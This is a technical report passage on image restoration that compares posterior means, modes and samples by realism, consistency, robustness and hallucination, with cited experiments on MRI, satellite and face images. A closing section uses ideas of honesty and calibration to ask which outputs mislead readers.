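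The second method, MAP-RPS, comes from *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and uses an existing diffusion model without further training. Estimating the posterior mean by averaging samples from such a model is slow, because each sample often takes hundreds of runs of the network. MAP-RPS instead finds the mode by adjusting a picture step by step to make it more probable. It then adds a chosen amount of noise to that picture and removes it by posterior sampling. The output is the mode if no noise is added, and the method is the same as ordinary posterior sampling if the maximum amount is added.

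This table shows reported results at an accurate setting and a realistic one. The MAP-RPS figures are for a version that works on compressed representations of photographs. FID values are comparable only within a row.

| Method and task | PSNR, accurate → realistic setting | FID, accurate → realistic setting |
|---|---|---|
| Flow map, faces with 90% of pixels missing | 27.29 → 26.03 | 48.9 → 46.8 |
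| Flow map, faces with motion blur | 29.79 → 29.42 | 53.7 → 52.6 |
| Flow map, animals with motion blur | 25.40 → 23.31 | 20.4 → 14.0 |
| MAP-RPS, photographs enlarged fourfold | 25.03 → 24.49 | 107.6 → 87.2 |
| MAP-RPS, blurred photographs | 26.42 → 25.59 | 90.8 → 85.0 |
| MAP-RPS, photographs with 50% of pixels missing | 28.14 → 27.22 | 61.4 → 92.2 |
| MAP-RPS, photographs with a reduced brightness range | 25.86 → 23.06 | 108.8 → 116.1 |

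In the flow map results, realism improves as accuracy falls. In theory, the realistic setting should also be more accurate than posterior sampling, but the evidence is mixed. On faces with missing pixels, it was 0.4 decibels more accurate than a posterior sampler that used the same trained network, but its FID was slightly worse.

For MAP-RPS, the realistic setting made both accuracy and realism worse on the photographs in the last two rows. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the low measurement noise in these tests, which left little uncertainty and made accuracy and realism agree more closely. That could explain why realism did not improve, but not why both got worse. A more likely cause is error in the sampling step, which they list as a limitation. FID is also a rough measure here because it was based on only 100 images.

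MAP-RPS is also unlikely to follow the best possible curve along its whole length. Its first stage assumes that the mode is close to the mean. Zhang and colleagues prove this for posteriors with one sharp peak, but it fails for a half-hidden digit that could be a 7 or a 9. At the perfect-realism end of the curve, even a perfect posterior sampler has twice the minimum error, which is usually more than perfect realism requires.

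### Does a realistic output have to be random?

Dividing the reading by √2 uses no random numbers, so the same reading always gives the same output. The outputs still follow the signal's distribution because the readings vary.

A fixed rule also works for the three-valued signal. It returns −1 for readings below −0.37, +1 for readings above 0.37 and 0 for anything in between. Over many readings, it outputs −1, 0 and +1 in 40%, 20% and 40% of cases, exactly the signal's proportions. Its average squared error is 0.56, compared with 0.85 for posterior samples and a minimum possible error of 0.42.

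Freirich and colleagues show that a fixed rule can be the best perfectly realistic output whenever the posterior means are spread smoothly over the whole space of possible signals. This condition fails when the measurement contains fewer numbers than the original, as with a shrunken photograph. In that case, their solution for bell-curve signals adds random noise, because a linear rule can't supply variation in directions that the measurement doesn't cover.

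### Why consistency requires randomness

These fixed rules are realistic, but they are not fully consistent with the data. When the data are noisy, the same original can produce many different readings, so degrading an output and comparing it with the reading is not a precise test of consistency. In *The Perception-Robustness Tradeoff in Deterministic Image Restoration*, Ohayon, Michaeli and Elad (2024) therefore call a rule consistent if, among all the cases where it gives a particular output, the readings are distributed as they would be if that output were the true original.

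The rule for the three-valued signal fails this test. When it returns 0, the reading is always within 0.37 of zero, but a true 0 gives a reading outside that range 71% of the time. Dividing the reading by √2 also fails, because an output of 1 always comes from a reading of 1.41, whereas true signals of 1 give readings scattered around 1. Noise could easily account for a gap of 0.41 in any single case, so the mismatch appears only when we compare many outputs with their readings.

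In their 2022 paper on random and deterministic restoration, Ohayon and colleagues proved that, for measurements without noise, only a posterior sampler is both perfectly realistic and perfectly consistent. The proof uses Bayes' rule, applied to the program's outputs:

P(output given measurement) = P(measurement given output) × P(output) ÷ P(measurement)

If the program is consistent, the first term on the right is the same as it would be for real originals, and if the program is also realistic, so is the second. The third term doesn't depend on the program. The left side must therefore equal the posterior, so the program is a posterior sampler. The same argument covers noisy measurements under the broader definition of consistency.

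A posterior sampler must be random when the data leave several possibilities open, because it returns different outputs for the same measurement. In the bell-curve example, requiring consistency as well as realism raises the minimum error from 0.586 to 1.

Whether consistency is worth that much depends on the task. An output that is inconsistent with noise-free data is not a plausible original, but one that fails the statistical test for consistency with noisy data may still be.

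### How a fixed rule can imitate randomness

A deterministic program can still come close to being both realistic and consistent, but only if it is extremely sensitive to its input. Ohayon and colleagues illustrate this with points spread evenly over a disk of radius 1. The program receives a point's horizontal position exactly and has to supply the vertical one. A consistent program keeps the horizontal position, so a fixed rule can only draw a curve through the disk. They use this rule, where *y* is the horizontal position:

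vertical position = √(1 − *y*²) × sin(*αy*)

With *α* = 1, the curve is gentle and misses most of the disk. With *α* = 50, it zigzags so tightly that 1,000 of its outputs score almost perfectly on standard measures of realism. But near the middle of the disk, moving the input by only 0.06 can then take the output from the top to the bottom, so small differences in the input vary the output much as random numbers would.

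The *Lipschitz constant* measures this sensitivity. It is the largest possible ratio between a change in the output and the change in the input that caused it:

|*f*(*y*₁) − *f*(*y*₂)| ≤ *K* × |*y*₁ − *y*₂|

where *f* is the program and *K* is the smallest number that makes this true for every pair of inputs. For the posterior mean in the bell-curve example, *K* is 0.5, because changing the reading by 1 changes the output by 0.5. The zigzag has a *K* of at least 50.

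In the robustness paper, Ohayon and colleagues prove a lower limit on this constant for any deterministic program, provided the data don't settle the answer:

*K* ≥ *a*/√*W* − *b*

Here *W* is a Wasserstein distance between the set of outputs paired with their measurements and the set of originals paired with theirs. It is zero only when the program is perfectly realistic and perfectly consistent. The constants *a* and *b* are positive and depend on the task. As *W* approaches zero, *K* grows without limit.

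Dividing the reading by √2 is perfectly realistic, yet its Lipschitz constant is only 0.71. Its outputs match the distribution of real signals, but the pairs of outputs and readings all lie on a straight line, whereas real pairs form a cloud. *W* is therefore well above zero, so this doesn't contradict the theorem, and the rule can be stable because it lacks consistency.

Nobody has worked out the theorem's constants for photographs, so we can't use it to calculate how sensitive a particular system is. It also concerns the most sensitive input, which might be rare. Ohayon and colleagues therefore measured the average sensitivity of 14 super-resolution networks. They changed each pixel of the input by at most one grey level, choosing the changes that would alter the output most. Networks with a smaller distance between real pairs and their own pairs tended to react more strongly. The main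 plots leave out networks far from this trend, but an appendix includes them.

A further experiment shows how this could matter in practice. The team shrank 1,000 pictures of faces to 32 by 32 pixels and added noise. They restored the faces with GFPGAN, a deterministic network that produces sharp faces, and had a classifier label each result as male or female. They then made barely visible changes to the small pictures to push the classifier towards "female". The share of restored faces with that label rose from 63.3% to 72.2%, and some gained make-up or jewellery. With a network trained only for accuracy, the share instead fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. That network was more stable but produced blurrier pictures.

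Random programs can avoid this conflict because they don't need small differences in the input to produce variety. In the 2022 paper, Ohayon and colleagues trained a deterministic network and a random one to fill in missing parts of faces, then trained both to resist small changes to the input. This made the deterministic network's pictures worse, while the random network's pictures stayed about as good and became more varied.

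### Consistency and realism in practice

JPEG compression is a good test because it lets us check consistency exactly. A JPEG file stores rounded numbers, so a restored image is consistent if its numbers round to the stored ones. In *High-Perceptual Quality JPEG Decoding via Posterior Sampling*, Man, Ohayon and colleagues (2022) trained a GAN with random outputs to restore heavily compressed photographs, penalizing it for disagreeing with the file. Afterwards they moved any number outside its permitted range to the nearest permitted value.

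This last step reduced the mismatch with the file from about one grey level to almost zero, and the FID barely changed, from 4.76 to 4.78. A similar network without the consistency penalty had an FID of 4.54, but its mismatch was about seven grey levels. Near-perfect consistency therefore reduced realism only slightly. But in tests on faces, larger penalties made the pictures less realistic. In theory, random programs can avoid this conflict, and Man and colleagues attribute it to imperfect training.

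They also found that a network given random numbers may not use them. In theory, training for realism and consistency alone should produce a posterior sampler. But when they trained a network this way, the random input had almost no effect, and outputs for the same file differed by only about half a grey level per pixel. Adding training targets, including one that rewards the right amount of variation, raised the difference to about five grey levels. So getting nearly the same picture every time from a restoration program is, on its own, weak evidence that the data determine the answer.

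## Does more realism mean more invented detail?

Suppose the data leave a 60% chance that a blurred digit is a particular 5 and a 40% chance that it is a particular 6. A program that returns a grey average of the two never shows a false digit. A program that always returns the sharp 5 shows a false digit in 40% of such cases. A program that samples does so in 48%, because it returns a 5 for a true 6 in 24% of cases and a 6 for a true 5 in another 24%. In this example, most of the invented detail comes from sharpness, and randomness adds a little more.

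Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, claim as a general law that more realism means more invented detail. They prove that a quantity they call uncertainty must rise as outputs become more realistic, and treat it as a measure of hallucination. The proof is sound for the quantities it defines, but those quantities are poor measures of invented detail.

### The bound

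Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. If *h* is the entropy and *d* the number of pixels, the *entropy power* is

*N* = exp(2*h*/*d*) ÷ 2πe

The constants make *N* equal the variance when the distribution is a single bell curve. For several independent bell curves, *N* is the geometric mean of their variances.

The *inherent uncertainty* of a restoration problem is the entropy power of the original once we know the measurement. For the bell-curve signal of the previous section, with variance 1 and noise of variance 1, it is the posterior variance, 0.5. Cohen and colleagues then define a function similar to the perception-distortion function:

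*U*(*P*) = the minimum entropy power of (output − original), given the measurement, over all programs whose distance from perfect realism is at most *P*

Their main theorem puts this minimum between two limits:

*η*(*P*) × *N* ≤ *U*(*P*) ≤ *η*(*P*) × *N*<sub>G</sub>

Here *N* is the inherent uncertainty, and *N*<sub>G</sub> is what it would be if the posterior were a bell curve with the same variances and covariances. The factor *η* is 2 at perfect realism and falls towards 1 as *P* grows:

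*η*(*P*) = 2*e*<sup>2*P*/*d*</sup> − √((2*e*<sup>2*P*/*d*</sup> − 1)² − 1)

The 2 comes from the standard inequality that the entropy power of a sum of independent quantities is at least the sum of their entropy powers. Given the measurement, the output and the original are independent. At perfect realism, as this theorem defines it, both follow the posterior, so each contributes *N* and the error has an entropy power of at least 2*N*.

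Cohen and colleagues also conclude that the conflict is more severe for larger images. At *P* = 1, the factor *η* is about 1.70 for 64 pixels and 1.94 for 2,048. But *η* depends only on *P*/*d*, and distances add up over independent pixels, so holding *P* at 1 as the image grows requires more realism from each pixel. If *P* grows in proportion to the number of pixels, *η* stays the same.

### Why the bound is not about invented detail

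Blau and Michaeli call a system realistic if its outputs, taken together, look like real images. Cohen and colleagues instead compare the outputs for each measurement with the posterior for that measurement, so their ideal observer sees the degraded image as well as the restored one. Under this definition, perfect realism means posterior sampling. The factor of 2 is therefore closely related to the doubled squared error of a posterior sample, and it doesn't apply to the more accurate outputs that are realistic only in Blau and Michaeli's sense.

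The uncertainty measure has a more serious problem. Entropy doesn't change when we shift a distribution. Once the measurement is fixed, a deterministic program's output is a fixed picture, and subtracting it from the original only shifts the posterior. Every deterministic program therefore has the lowest possible uncertainty, whatever it returns. The bell-curve signal shows the effect:

| Output | Entropy power of the error | Average squared error | Realistic over many readings? | Matches the posterior at each reading? |
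|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posterior mean | 0.5 | 0.500 | no | no |
| Reading ÷ √2 | 0.5 | 0.586 | yes | no |
| Posterior mean plus 10 | 0.5 | 100.5 | no | no |
| Posterior sample | 1.0 | 1.000 | yes | yes |

A restorer that drew the same tumour into every scan would, like the third row, have minimal uncertainty but a false detail in almost every output. Conversely, adding random grain to the posterior mean would produce high uncertainty without inventing anything that looks like content.

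The definition also fails when the measurement fixes part of the image exactly. If one pixel is known and another has a variance of 100, the geometric mean of the variances is √(0 × 100) = 0. By this definition, a photograph with a missing block has no inherent uncertainty, and the theorem shows only that uncertainty is at least zero. Counting only what the measurement leaves undetermined could fix this.

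The theorem shows that a program whose outputs follow the posterior for every input must make more widely spread errors than one that always returns the same answer for a given input. That is a drawback for anyone who wants repeatable results, but it doesn't show that more realistic systems invent more detail.

### What the experiments measured

Cohen and colleagues tested 16 methods of enlarging BSD100 photographs fourfold. They scored realism with three networks that rate single images without seeing the original. Entropy is very hard to estimate for whole images, so they measured uncertainty with an upper bound, the geometric mean of the variances in the covariance matrix of the errors. No method combined low uncertainty with high realism, and among the methods that came closest, a modest gain in realism went with a large rise in uncertainty.

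They also used a diffusion model to fill in missing parts of pictures, varying how much randomness enters at each step. Across 11 settings, the less uncertain outputs again tended to have lower quality scores. The effect was small, though, with the uncertainty measure varying by only about 3%.

The upper bound is a weak substitute for what the theorem describes. Networks such as EDSR are deterministic, so by the definition they should all have the same minimum uncertainty. An error covariance across many images can separate them only because it reflects how wrong they are. It is also closely tied to squared error, which is the ordinary mean of the same variances when the errors average to zero. The strong link that Cohen and colleagues report between uncertainty and distortion is therefore partly a result of how they measured uncertainty. In an appendix, they estimated entropy directly on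 patches of 9 by 9 pixels and found the same trends. That answers the first doubt about the upper bound but not the doubts about the definition, and none of these tests involved counting false details.

### Details that the measurement cannot see

Iagaru and colleagues start from the measurement instead of realism, and their theory uses no probabilities. The *feasible set* of a measurement contains every realistic image that could have produced it, given a limit on the noise. For a digit with its top hidden, the feasible set might be a 7 and a 9. The set's diameter is the distance between its two most different images, and the *worst-case kernel size* is the largest diameter across all measurements.

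They call a hallucination a *detail transfer*. The detail is something that could be added to a true image *x* while leaving it realistic, such as the loop that turns a 7 into a 9. A system transfers the detail if, given measurements of *x*, it returns pictures within some distance *η* of "*x* plus the detail" and at least *η* from *x* itself.

Several results follow for systems whose outputs are realistic and consistent with the data:

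- **The false detail must be almost invisible in the measurement.** The output and the true image both fit the data to within the noise, so their own noise-free measurements differ by at most twice the noise limit.
- **No false detail can be larger than the worst-case kernel size**, because the output and the truth are in the same feasible set.
- **Accuracy on one image causes errors on its look-alikes.** If a network reliably restores a scan that shows a cyst, and a healthy brain could give the same data, the network must also draw a cyst in the healthy brain.

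Another theorem shows that some hallucination is inevitable when a consistent system's outputs vary too little. Suppose its outputs for one measurement all lie within *η* of each other, where *η* is less than half the diameter of the feasible set. As with the noisy digits, any output *z* lies at least half the diameter from one of the two most different members of the set. If that member is the truth, every output is near *z* but *z* is far from the truth, and the difference between *z* and the truth is a transferred detail. These details are small in the sense that none exceeds the diameter. The same conclusion holds for a system that is too stable, meaning noise barely changes its output. A better measurement reduces the problem because it shrinks the feasible set.

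The theorem guarantees only that some original and some noise lead to a false detail, so it doesn't establish how often this happens. It also has two exceptions, which correspond to the outputs this report compares. It doesn't cover a blurry average, because that isn't a realistic image. It also doesn't cover a sampler whose outputs range widely over the feasible set, because it requires outputs to be concentrated. But the second exception holds only if the viewer sees the whole range, since a single sample is one sharp picture, which is as concentrated as an output can be.

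Realism therefore matters in this account, though differently than in Cohen and colleagues' bound. Missing data create the look-alikes, and a system that must return one realistic picture has to choose among them.

### Brain scans and satellite images

Iagaru and colleagues tested the theory on more than 16,500 brain slices from fastMRI, a public collection of scans. They kept about an eighth of the frequency data and restored the images with a U-Net, a standard deterministic network. They first searched the collection for pairs of scans with nearly the same measurement but found none close enough.

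So they built look-alikes by cutting a detail out of one scan, removing the part that would change the recorded frequencies, and blending the rest into another scan. If the result still looked realistic, no restorer could tell from the data whether the detail was there. Blood vessels passed this test, both when added and when removed, and so did a cyst near the centre of the brain. The U-Net's reconstruction was almost the same with and without the cyst, and showed no cyst in either case. If the patient had really had that cyst, the U-Net would have invented healthy tissue in its place. Removing the part of a larger mass that affects the recorded data visibly changed the mass, and it was unclear whether it still looked realistic.

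They also swapped the central ventricle, a fluid-filled space, between scans, which gave 1,686 pairs after they dropped unsuitable cases. For each pair, the larger of the U-Net's two errors was rarely as low as the limit, which is half the difference between the two versions, but it was of the same order of magnitude. To reach the limit, the U-Net would have needed to return the midpoint of the two versions.

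For satellite images, they used a diffusion model that sharpens pictures from 10 metres per pixel to 2.5. One pair showed the same buildings in good and bad condition, yet looked nearly identical at low resolution. When they tried to remove a group of houses in the same way, the houses only blurred. Houses of that size leave a trace in the data, so a consistent system can be trusted about whether they exist, but not about their condition.

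They then cut the satellite images into more than 160,000 small patches and searched for look-alikes automatically. The model's error was often at the lower limit, which suggests that its outputs were close to the middle of the feasible set. At this fine scale the model was in effect averaging, although diffusion models are supposed to return sharp samples.

The approach has practical limits. A finite collection of images misses some look-alikes, so it understates the ambiguity. The pasting test works only when the measurement process is known and linear. It also requires a person to choose which detail to question and judge whether the result looks real.

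### How researchers count false details

Counting hallucinations requires a definition, and even experts disagree about individual cases. *HalluGen* (Kim, Tregidgo and colleagues, 2025) had two experts mark false regions in 50 images. Their agreement was 0.30, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the usual threshold for reliable labels is 0.60.

Recent definitions of hallucination differ on whether a false detail must be noticeable, large or at odds with the data. Kim and colleagues separate *intrinsic* hallucinations, which conflict with the measurement, from *extrinsic* ones, which fit it but are wrong. *Hallucination Score* (2025) bases its definition on what people would notice in an enlarged photograph. In *CHEM* (2025), Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues look for texture errors larger than a statistical margin. Jin and colleagues separate visible artefacts (Type I) from plausible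 details that the data don't support (Type II).

| Method | What counts | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Pasting test of Iagaru and colleagues | A realistic detail that could be added or removed without changing the data | A known linear measurement process and a human judge, but no original |
| *Hallucination Score* | Content that conflicts with the small picture, or differs from the original in a way people find wrong | The small picture, the original and a multimodal language model |
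| CHEM | Errors in local patterns beyond a calibrated margin | Originals, both for calibration and for testing |
| HalluGen detector | Intrinsic and extrinsic false structures | Labelled examples for training, then only the output and the measurement |
| Type I and Type II | Visible artefacts and plausible unsupported details | Human judges, with the original for Type II |

For the *Hallucination Score*, GPT-4o compares the small picture, the output and the original, and rates hallucination from 1 (severe) to 5 (little or none). Eleven people rated 276 images, and GPT-4o's ratings were about as close to the human average as those of individual raters. This definition of hallucination suits phone cameras, where the main worry is a garbled sign or a distorted face. It suits medicine poorly because it tolerates false details that don't look out of place, such as a small, convincing cyst.

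CHEM breaks an image into wavelets, which are small patterns at different positions and scales. For each pattern, it uses a set of images with known originals to find a margin around the system's estimate that contains the true value at least 99% of the time. The score is the average amount by which true values fall outside the margin. This picks out concentrated errors well. On one galaxy image, the CHEM maps were concentrated on about 1.5% to 2.7% of the picture, compared with 43% for a map of the raw error.

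But the margin is based on the system's own errors. A system that often makes a certain mistake gets a wider margin for it, so CHEM can miss a false detail that appears regularly. CHEM also treats missing patterns the same as invented ones. It agrees only loosely with an older method that maps errors that the measurement cannot detect. Li and colleagues compared the 1% of pixels that each method flagged most strongly on that galaxy image. Only 3% to 5% of all the pixels flagged by either method were flagged by both, although this was still 6 to 11 times the overlap expected by chance.

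HalluGen gets around the shortage of labels by making false details on purpose. A diffusion model restores a brain scan while the program pushes chosen patches away from the truth. Kim and colleagues made an ordinary restoration, an intrinsic version and an extrinsic version of each of 1,450 slices, for a total of 4,350 images. Two experts who tried to tell the altered images from ordinary restorations were right 50.5% of the time, no better than guessing.

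They then tested whether common image measures detect the false patches. They scored each measure by its AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen altered image as worse than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is chance. LPIPS, which compares features from a neural network, scored 0.51 for intrinsic and 0.50 for extrinsic hallucinations. PSNR scored 0.59 and 0.51. A new measure that gives more weight to the worst patches scored 0.76 to 0.82 for intrinsic and 0.72 to 0.75 for extrinsic hallucinations, depending on the network used. All of these measures need the original image for comparison.

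Kim and colleagues also trained a detector that doesn't. Its AUC was 0.91 for intrinsic hallucinations, 0.77 for extrinsic ones and 0.73 for the outputs of real restoration networks. Extrinsic hallucinations fit the data by definition, so the detector may be relying on signs that the patch is unusual or on traces of how the program made it. The extrinsic patches fitted the measurement better than the ordinary restorations did, with an average error of 0.003 against 0.006, and the detector could have learned to use that difference. The 0.73 for real outputs is therefore a better guide to how the detector would perform in use, though it depends on labels that people assigned by eye.

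### Do sharper systems invent more in practice?

*Hallucination Score* gives the most direct comparison. This table shows its results for 3,000 test images enlarged fourfold. MUSIQ is a network that rates how good a picture looks without comparing it to the original. Bicubic enlargement is simple smoothing between pixels, Swin2SR is a network trained for low error, and the other methods are diffusion models.

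| System | MUSIQ (higher looks better) | PSNR in decibels | *Hallucination Score* (5 is best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic | 19.9 | 25.04 | 4.67 |
| Swin2SR | 44.4 | 25.75 | 3.38 |
| StableSR | 65.9 | 23.26 | 3.36 |
| SeeSR | 68.7 | 23.68 | 2.99 |
| PASD | 65.5 | 23.55 | 2.54 |
| SeeSR, fine-tuned | 70.3 | 23.02 | 3.85 |
| PASD, fine-tuned | 70.2 | 22.52 | 3.74 |

Among the first five systems, the blurriest has the fewest noticeable false details and the diffusion models tend to have the most. Across individual images, the correlation between MUSIQ and the *Hallucination Score* is weak (−0.23).

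The last two rows break the pattern. They show the same diffusion models after 200 steps of extra training that rewarded them for a good MUSIQ rating and for matching the original's features in DINO, a network that captures the content of images. Noticeable false details became much rarer, and the pictures didn't get blurrier. The rise in MUSIQ is weak evidence of better quality because it was a training target, but Q-Align, a quality score that wasn't, hardly changed (from 3.98 to 3.92 for SeeSR and from 3.75 to 3.86 for PASD). Squared error got slightly worse. GPT-4o, not people, marked the fine-tuned outputs, and the researchers had chosen the DINO features partly because they correlate with its marks. Even so, the original models were evidently inventing more detail than they needed to produce images that sharp.

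Li and colleagues found that hallucination can rise even when a network isn't trained for realism. They trained a U-Net to sharpen blurred pictures of galaxies by minimising ordinary error. After a certain point, its CHEM score on test images got worse while its training error kept falling. They say this agrees with Cohen and colleagues, who actually found the opposite relationship, with uncertainty and error rising together. Overfitting is a likely cause, because a network that has memorised its training images may add their textures to new ones. A far smaller network, with about 22,000 adjustable numbers instead of 7.8 million, had a similar squared error and a much better CHEM score.

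Jin and colleagues trace one source of false detail in diffusion models to the sampling procedure. Each step combines a *prior update*, which makes the picture more plausible, with a correction that pulls it towards the data. Where the data contain little information, the correction can't remove what the prior update has added. As a remedy, they take a small trial step against the direction of the prior update, recompute the update there, and apply the recomputed update to the current picture. They don't change the rule for the data correction.

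They tested this on photographs of faces with a large square missing. Excluding ties, judges who didn't see the original preferred the new version in 91.9% of cases, and those who did preferred it in 91.1%. On blurred photographs of varied subjects, most comparisons were ties. PSNR also improved on the faces, so part of the gain may come from pictures that are closer to a cautious average. The judges compared two versions of a picture and didn't count the false details that remained in the better one.

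## What would a user wrongly conclude from each kind of output?

To judge which output misleads people most, we have to compare what readers believe after seeing each one. Counting false details isn't enough, because a reader who discounts a sharp false detail isn't misled by it, and a blurry picture with no false details can still leave the wrong impression.

### When an output is misleading

In *Lying and Deception in Games*, Sobel (2019) distinguishes lying from deception. A lie is a statement the speaker believes is false under the accepted meaning of its words, whatever its effect on the audience. A message is deceptive if it leaves the audience with beliefs further from the truth than another message the speaker could have sent would have. A restored picture has no such accepted meaning, so it is hard to call a lie, but it can change what people believe.

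Sobel's speaker knows the truth, but a restorer has only the posterior. The LessWrong post *a criteron for deception* gives an informal test that fits this case better, which is whether the mental image a statement conveys matches the speaker's own understanding. Combining the two ideas, we can call a generator's output *misleading* if it leaves its reader with beliefs further from the posterior than another available output would.

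By this definition, the same picture can mislead one reader and not another. Sobel notes that if buyers fully expect sellers to exaggerate, the sellers' claims are lies but deceive nobody. Similarly, a researcher who knows that a picture is one random draw isn't misled by it. The cases below assume a reader who takes the output at face value and fully believes a crisp picture, though real users may not.

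The definition also depends on what else the program could have returned. The more probable digit is the least misleading output if the program can only return crisp digits, but either crisp digit is misleading if it can also print the odds.

### Two senses of honesty

In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) call a system truthful if it avoids stating falsehoods, and honest if it asserts only what it believes. They also describe a broader ideal, which includes being well calibrated, open about the limits of one's knowledge and careful not to mislead with true statements. Some of these requirements apply to a system's whole record and others to each statement, so a system can meet one kind and fail the other.

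Suppose a program restores 1,000 blurred digits, each with a 60% chance of being a 5 and a 40% chance of being a 6. If it samples, it returns about 600 fives and 400 sixes. The program is *honest in frequency* because each digit appears about as often in its outputs as in the originals. But only about 520 outputs match their own originals, as calculated in the previous section. Every output also looks certain, although none has more than a 60% chance of being right. The program is therefore not *honest in the single case*, which would require each output to convey no more confidence than the data support.

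Evans and colleagues argue that a claim can be unacceptable even if it is more than 50% likely to be true, when the speaker suggests much more confidence than it deserves. A crisp 5 is unacceptable in this way if the reader treats it as a claim. A crisp 6 is worse, because it is more likely to be false than true under the program's own posterior. Evans and colleagues call a statement a "negligent falsehood" if it is unacceptably likely to be false and the system could feasibly have recognised this. Their standards are for systems that make statements in language, so they apply to pictures only as far as people read pictures as statements.

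*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes a similar distinction for language models, between calibration and what it calls faithfulness. Calibration is measured over many answers. A model that attaches 60% confidence to every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which answers are wrong. Faithfulness applies to each answer, and requires the expressed confidence to match the model's internal confidence in that answer.

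*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) turns this into a score:

faithfulness = 1 − the average gap between decisiveness and confidence

Both quantities run from 0 to 1, and the average is over the assertions in a response. If we extend the score to pictures and give a crisp digit a decisiveness of 1, the 5 scores 0.6 and the 6 scores 0.4. A program that samples has an average score of 0.52, which is also its chance of being right.

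An answer can be honest in the single case without being correct. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) points out that faithfulness depends on whether an answer matches the model's own confidence, not the facts. A program that reports a 60% chance that a digit is a 5 is still honest in this sense if the digit is a 6. If its posterior is accurate, the stated odds are also honest in frequency.

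### A digit that is probably a 5

We can again use the total variation distance to measure how far a reader's belief is from the posterior. If the reader fully believes a crisp picture, this distance equals the probability that the picture is wrong.

| What the program returns | What the reader believes | Distance from the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| A crisp 5 | It is a 5 | 0.4 |
| A crisp 6 | It is a 6 | 0.6 |
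| A smear that the reader recognises as a 5 or a 6 | Each is equally likely | 0.1 |
| A smear that the reader can't read at all | All ten digits are equally likely | 0.8 |
| The odds, 60% to 40% | A 5 with probability 0.6 | 0 |

The mode is always the 5, which is at a distance of 0.4 and is right 60% of the time. Sampling has an average distance of 0.48 and is right 52% of the time, so this reader is worse off with it on both measures.

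The average might do better or worse than either, depending on whether the reader can tell which digits it blends. By this distance, an unreadable smear misleads more than a crisp 5, although the smear's reader knows they are uncertain. The Kullback-Leibler divergence reverses the ranking, at about 1.6 for the smear and infinity for either crisp digit, because someone who is certain of one digit has ruled out another that could well be correct. Which ranking is right depends on whether it is worse to learn nothing or to be falsely certain, and much of the disagreement over averages and samples is about that question.

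In *Trustworthy SR*, Korkmaz, Cirakman and colleagues (2024) imagine such a digit as evidence in court, where the prosecution insists it is a 5 and the defence insists it is a 6. They generated 324 samples with a diffusion model and asked 30 people to identify the digit and pick the two most helpful samples. Twenty-two people saw a 5 and eight saw a 6. The team then averaged the five most popular samples into one picture.

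One random sample shouldn't decide the case, but the vote measures how people read the samples, not how probable each digit is. Combining only the favourites also tends to hide the evidence for the 6. A juror who trusted the final picture could become certain of the 5, so telling the jury how the 30 people voted would mislead them less.

### A lesion that is probably absent

Suppose a scan leaves a 10% chance of a lesion at a particular place. This table shows what would happen, on average, with 1,000 such patients, 100 of whom have the lesion.

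| Output | Scans that show a lesion | Real lesions shown | False lesions shown | Scans that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 100 | 10 | 90 | 180 (18%) |
| Mode | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 (10%) |
| Average | All 1,000, at a tenth of full contrast | 100, faintly | 900, faintly | Depends on how people read a faint mark |

The samples contain the right number of lesions, but mostly in the wrong patients. Nine in ten of the lesions they show are false, and they miss nine in ten of the real ones. The mode is wrong less often, but all its errors are missed lesions. A doctor who relied on it would conclude that none of the 1,000 patients had a lesion.

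The average contains a trace of the lesion in every scan, but the trace may be too faint to notice. If the lesion would be 30 units darker than the surrounding tissue, the average shows it only 3 units darker. A reader who notices the mark might think it is a definite but faint lesion. A certain lesion with a tenth of the usual contrast would produce exactly the same average, so no reader could tell from the average whether the lesion is uncertain or just faint.

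In *Deep Bayesian Inversion*, Adler and Öktem (2018) describe a real case in which the feature was probably present. They simulated a CT scan at 2% of the normal X-ray dose and trained a GAN on nine other patients' scans to produce posterior samples. The average of 1,000 samples showed a dark spot in the patient's liver. To test whether the spot was real, they measured how much darker it was than the surrounding liver in each sample, and counted it as present if the difference was more than 10 units on the CT brightness scale. It was present in over 95% of the samples, and the full-dose scan confirmed that it was real.

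The average underestimated the spot's contrast, so a reader would correctly conclude that the spot exists but think it less pronounced than it is. Single samples looked real to an untrained eye, but some contained misplaced white blobs that resembled blood vessels. Adler and Öktem trace these blobs to the training patients, who had received a contrast agent. A reader who saw only one such sample could mistake a blob for a real vessel. The blobs varied strongly between samples, so averaging would tend to fade them. This result comes from a single patient, so it doesn't establish that the 95% figure is calibrated.

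### Does blur warn the reader?

The main argument for the average is that blur discourages false confidence, since a user won't mistake a grey smear for a definite 6. *Hallucination Score* makes this argument for phone cameras, where developers of digital zoom consider blur a smaller risk than a picture that is sharp, detailed and completely wrong.

*Null-Space Diffusion Restoration with Adaptive Uncertainty-Guided Fusion for Ultrasound Speckle Reduction* (2026) describes a program that tries to blur ultrasound scans only where needed. It draws several samples and mixes their average with one sharp sample. Where the samples agree, the sharp one gets a weight of up to 30%, which preserves edges and fine anatomy. Where they disagree, its weight falls to about 2%, which suppresses most invented detail but would still leave a rare lesion faint. A lesion with a 10% chance of being present in such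 a region would appear at about 10% of its contrast, or 12% if the sharp sample happened to contain it.

Blur is also an unreliable warning. Clouds, skin and out-of-focus backgrounds are smooth in real photographs, so a viewer can't tell whether a patch is smooth because the subject looked that way or because averaging blurred it. And averaging doesn't always produce blur. Friedman and Weiss's shoe could have been almost any colour, but someone who saw the grey average would probably conclude that the shoe was grey.

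The average can also hide something that is certain. Suppose a patient definitely has one lesion, equally likely to be in any of ten places. The average then shows ten marks, each at a tenth of full contrast. A reader who can't see the marks concludes that the patient is healthy, and one who can may conclude that there are ten lesions. Both conclusions have zero probability under the posterior. *prNet* (2025), which recovers images from measurements that have lost a wave's phase, draws samples for a related reason. The paper notes that the reconstruction with the least distortion discards the uncertainty and the separate possibilities in the posterior.

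### What samples are good for

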